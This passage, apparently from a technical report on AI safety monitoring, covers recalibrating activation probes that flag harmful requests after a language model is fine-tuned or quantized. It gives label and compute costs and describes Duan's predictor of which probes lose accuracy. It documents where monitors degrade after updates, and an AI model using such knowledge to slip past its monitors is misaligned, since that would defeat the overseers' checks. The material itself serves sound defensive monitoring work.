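Most recalibrations need computing time but no new labels, if someone stored the right prompts when building the monitor. In the table, we assume 5,000 harmless prompts for a threshold and 100 harmful prompts for each of three categories of misuse. Shire and Kim also used 5,000 harmless prompts in their later experiments.

| Task | Prompts to score | New labels |
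|---|---|---|
| Check the false-positive rate and reset the threshold | 5,000 stored | None |
| Check detection | 300 stored | None |
| Reset the threshold after a change in traffic | 1,000 recent | 10 to 20 |
| Realign activations and reset the threshold | 1,000 through both models, then 5,000 | None |
| Retrain a probe that detects harmful requests | 4,000 stored, then 5,000 | None |
| Retrain a probe that predicts the model's behavior | 4,000, then 5,000 | 4,000 |

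Recalibrating after a change in traffic requires few labels because only the highest scores determine the threshold. With 1,000 recent prompts and a 1% false-positive target, the engineer needs the tenth-highest harmless score. A reviewer can read down from the highest-scoring prompt until they find ten harmless ones. If 2.5% of the prompts are harmful and 40% of those score near the top, the reviewer will read about 20 prompts. They don't need to find the harmful prompts further down, since removing those would change the required rank by less than one.

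Scoring takes little compute, even with monthly fine-tuning. Sixteen checks of 5,300 prompts each come to about 85,000 prompts a year, or 2.3% of the traffic of a service that receives 10,000 a day. The model doesn't have to generate answers for most of these tasks, which reduces the compute further. If all twelve monthly fine-tunes required retraining a probe that predicts behavior, however, reviewers would have to label 48,000 answers a year.

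### Which monitors to recheck first

When labels are scarce, an engineer can start with the monitors that an update is most likely to have damaged. Duan trained a model to predict how much each probe's AUROC would change, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. That information includes the kind of update, the monitoring task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and the distance between the average positive and negative activations.

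Duan tested the predictor on new situations by leaving one group of results out of its training data and comparing the predicted order with the actual order. The table gives the average Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The lookup tables predict the average change seen in similar cases.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
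|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitoring task | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Duan decided in advance that the predictor should beat the best lookup table by at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and it did so in three. It helped least on an unfamiliar model, which is unsurprising because the study included only two models. The figures are probably a little optimistic, since each is the best result from several predictors and sets of features. Most of the accuracy came from simply identifying the model, update, task and layer. In a comparison of features, a predictor given only those four reached 0.669, while one given every feature reached 0.703.

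When only 30% of the cases could be rechecked, ranking them by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than using a lookup table or random order. Rechecking 30% of the cases at random would find about 30% of the large drops, while a perfect ranking would find nearly all of them, because about 30% of all cases had a large drop.

The predictor saves less work than this suggests, because all the probes on a model can share one run of the stored harmless prompts. Rechecking every false-positive rate therefore takes hardly more computation than rechecking one, and prioritizing matters mainly for probes that need newly labeled answers. Duan also had 2,520 earlier results to train the predictor on, which a team with a new monitor won't have. Such a team could start from the pattern he found, rechecking privacy probes before refusal probes and fine-tuned models before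 quantized ones.

Duan describes the predictor as a way to set priorities, not as a substitute for measurement. Measurement is even more important for alarm rates, because the predictor does not predict them and they can change greatly while AUROC stays the same.
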